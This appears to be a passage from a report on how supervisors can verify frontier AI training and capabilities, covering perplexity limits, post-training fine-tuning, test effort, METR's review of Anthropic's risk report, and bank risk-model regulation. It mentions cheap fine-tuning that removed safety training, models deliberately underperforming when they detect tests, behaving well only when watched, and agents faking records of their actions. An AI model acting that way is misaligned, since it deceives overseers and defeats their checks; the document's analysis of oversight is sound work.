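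A developer could also game the measure, making its model score worse than it should in order to stay within a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the true token a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch a subtler one, auditors might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to see whether its score suddenly improves. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a developer has a legitimate reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

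Comparisons of perplexity between companies have a simpler flaw. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would seem to have reached that range without being any better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this example. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies also use different test data, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable.

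Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. On balance, they support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into better training methods, so that unused improvements don't accumulate. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

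This defence concerns using perplexity as a brake, which can be useful even if it is crude. Inferring a model's abilities from its perplexity is harder. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and that developers may not be testing for them today. A supervisor who verified a score of 0.69 would have reason to expect new capabilities, but wouldn't know whether to look for them in biology, hacking or mathematics.

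### Changes after the recorded training

A supervisor also has to ask whether the model people use still has the abilities it had when the record ended. Fine-tuning can change them cheaply. In a 2023 experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The examples taught the model little but made it willing to use knowledge it already had. For a model with a trillion weights, five passes through ten examples of 1,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10^17 operations, which is three billionths of a 10^26 limit and too little to notice in any compute total.

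The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small businesses that adapt a model for ordinary purposes, but a company can also change a model's behaviour completely with far less compute than that.

Tools and agent software can add abilities without changing the weights. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured such gains by the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. Most of the methods it examined were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than twentyfold. They included access to tools, better prompts, programs that direct a model through a long task, and light fine-tuning, which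 typically cost less than 1% of the original training. With a fivefold gain, the running example's model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, would perform on some tasks like one trained with 4 × 10^26.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that, at the beginning of 2026, agents with simple, general-purpose software would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, while agents with the best available software would solve 87%. A supervisor who assumed the lower figure would badly underestimate what a user with the best software could do.

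A developer can log its own changes to the fine-tuning, instructions and tools of its service, but not what customers build around the model on their own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the supervisor may never hear about it. A closed model is easier to monitor because customers have to send their requests to the developer, but the developer can't tell from a request everything the customer's program will do with the answer.

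A conclusion that a model can't do a task therefore needs an expiry date, and it is defensible only if it states which tools the model had, how much computation it could use per task, and when it was tested.

### Interpreting the record

A true, complete and current record can still be hard to understand. Frontier datasets are too large for people to read. Reading 15 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute without a break would take one person around 85,000 years, so a supervisor has to rely on filters and samples. These can find known kinds of dangerous text but don't reveal what the model learned from the rest. Research in 2026 found that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

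Even a record of only 13 numbers can be explained in more than one way. The sudden fall in OpenAI's perplexity in 2026 might mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. Plenty of unused computing power then allowed several larger runs soon afterwards. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the rate of improvement may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

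These explanations have very different implications for how quickly a supervisor should act, and perplexity scores alone can't show which is right. More process evidence, such as the amount of compute in each run and the dates on which staff found each improvement, could show whether the gains accumulated over two years or arrived in a few months.

### What test scores leave out

Process evidence provides information that tests of the model don't. To interpret a test score, a supervisor needs to know which checkpoint the developer tested, how hard the testers tried, and what the model's training rewarded. The score shows none of these, but verifying the identity claim establishes which checkpoint was tested.

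Effort matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and testers report that it failed. If they gave it one attempt, few tools and no fine-tuning, they might miss a real ability 60% of the time. The chance that the model has the ability is then still

0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%

If evaluators gave the model hundreds of attempts, good agent software and extra training on similar tasks, they might miss a real ability only 10% of the time. If the model still failed, the chance that it has the ability would fall to about 4%. A less thorough test could also end in a report that the model failed. The supervisor can tell the two tests apart with a log of the attempts, tools, computation and staff time.

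Training records can also contain evidence of capability that a later test missed. Suppose a reinforcement learning log shows that the model solved 70% of its hacking exercises by the end of May, but testers report 20% on similar exercises in June. The June exercises may have been harder, or the testers may have used poor tools. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and underperformed deliberately. Training rewarded the model for solving the exercises, so the 70% is probably closer to what it can do, and the supervisor should ask for an explanation of the gap before relying on the 20%.

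This kind of comparison becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of testing and training, and today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse. A model that behaves well because it knows somebody is watching can make a test score misleading, but it can't change the number of operations its training took or the tasks its developer chose. It may still be able to fake records of its own actions, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

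The rewards used in training also give evidence of what a model is inclined to do, not only what it can do. A model may be able to disable a monitoring system but never do so. If thousands of training tasks rewarded it for getting around obstacles by any means, a supervisor has reason to worry even when no test finds a problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, shows how the two kinds of evidence combine in practice. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to its conclusion.

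METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review suggests that a well-documented process can't replace knowledge of a model's capabilities. Experienced evaluators looked at how Anthropic trains, tests and monitors its models, and they were most reassured by a judgement about what the models couldn't yet do. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic's procedures stay the same.

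Still, the inside evidence lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. A supervisor with only the public report would have overrated the safeguards.

### Supervising banks' risk models

Bank supervisors have a longer record of relying on a process they can inspect in place of a risk they can't observe directly. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses don't fall on depositors. Under the Basel II accord of 2004, a bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs if the supervisor approves the models and the bank's process for validating them. A main input is the bank's estimate of how likely each borrower is to default within a year.

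A low estimate of the default rate saves the bank money. For a typical set of corporate loans worth €100 million, the Basel II formula requires about €7.4 million of capital if the default rate is 1% and €9.2 million if it is 2%. A bank that estimates 1% when the true rate is 2% therefore holds about a fifth less capital than it should.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older standard rules, including loans made by the same bank. They used data on individual loans to compare the estimated risks with actual defaults. Their main findings were:

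- The banks' estimates were too low. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted.
- Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks needed less capital for them.
- The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

A later version of the study, published in 2022, found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

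The financial crisis in the years after 2007 could have led even a model built in good faith to predict too few defaults. The comparison with loans under the standard rules makes this explanation less convincing, because the crisis affected those borrowers too. The higher interest rates are even harder to explain as an innocent mistake. Supervisors had approved the models, but the estimates still drifted in the banks' favor.

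AI supervision closely resembles this in some respects. The developer, like the bank, knows more than the supervisor, produces the assessment itself, and benefits from a reassuring answer. An auditor could correctly attest that a developer followed its approved method for assessing cyber risk, even if many small choices within that method all lowered the estimated risk. As with the interest rates, a supervisor can check what a developer reports against how it acts. If a company rates a model's hacking ability as modest but lets only a few trusted employees use it, the supervisor should ask why.

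The comparison applies less well to plain facts about training. A default probability is a judgement that leaves a lot of room for optimism, whereas the number of operations in a run or the hash of a checkpoint has a correct value that a verifier can check. The German results are therefore a stronger warning about developers' risk assessments than about their compute logs.

The greatest difference is that bank supervisors eventually learn whether the models were right. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans with an estimated annual default rate of 1%, and the true rate is 1.75%. About 175 borrowers will default in a year instead of 100, far more than chance would explain if the defaults were independent. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a supervisor might need several years of data to find the error, but will eventually find it. Suppose instead that a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at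 1 in 1,000 a year, and the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% under the developer's estimate and 90% under the true figure, so a decade of experience would barely distinguish them. The model would also have been replaced many times by then.

AI supervisors can check a developer's predictions against events that are more common than disasters, such as safeguard failures or attempts to get round monitoring. This would be the closest equivalent to comparing a bank's estimates of loan defaults with actual defaults, although nobody knows how reliably minor incidents predict a disaster.

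Banking regulators have also limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, would eventually have to be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of tests and security measures for every model above some threshold, regardless of the developer's own assessment. AI has no equivalent of the standard banking formula, so supervisors would have to base this minimum on training compute, perplexity or a set of common tests.
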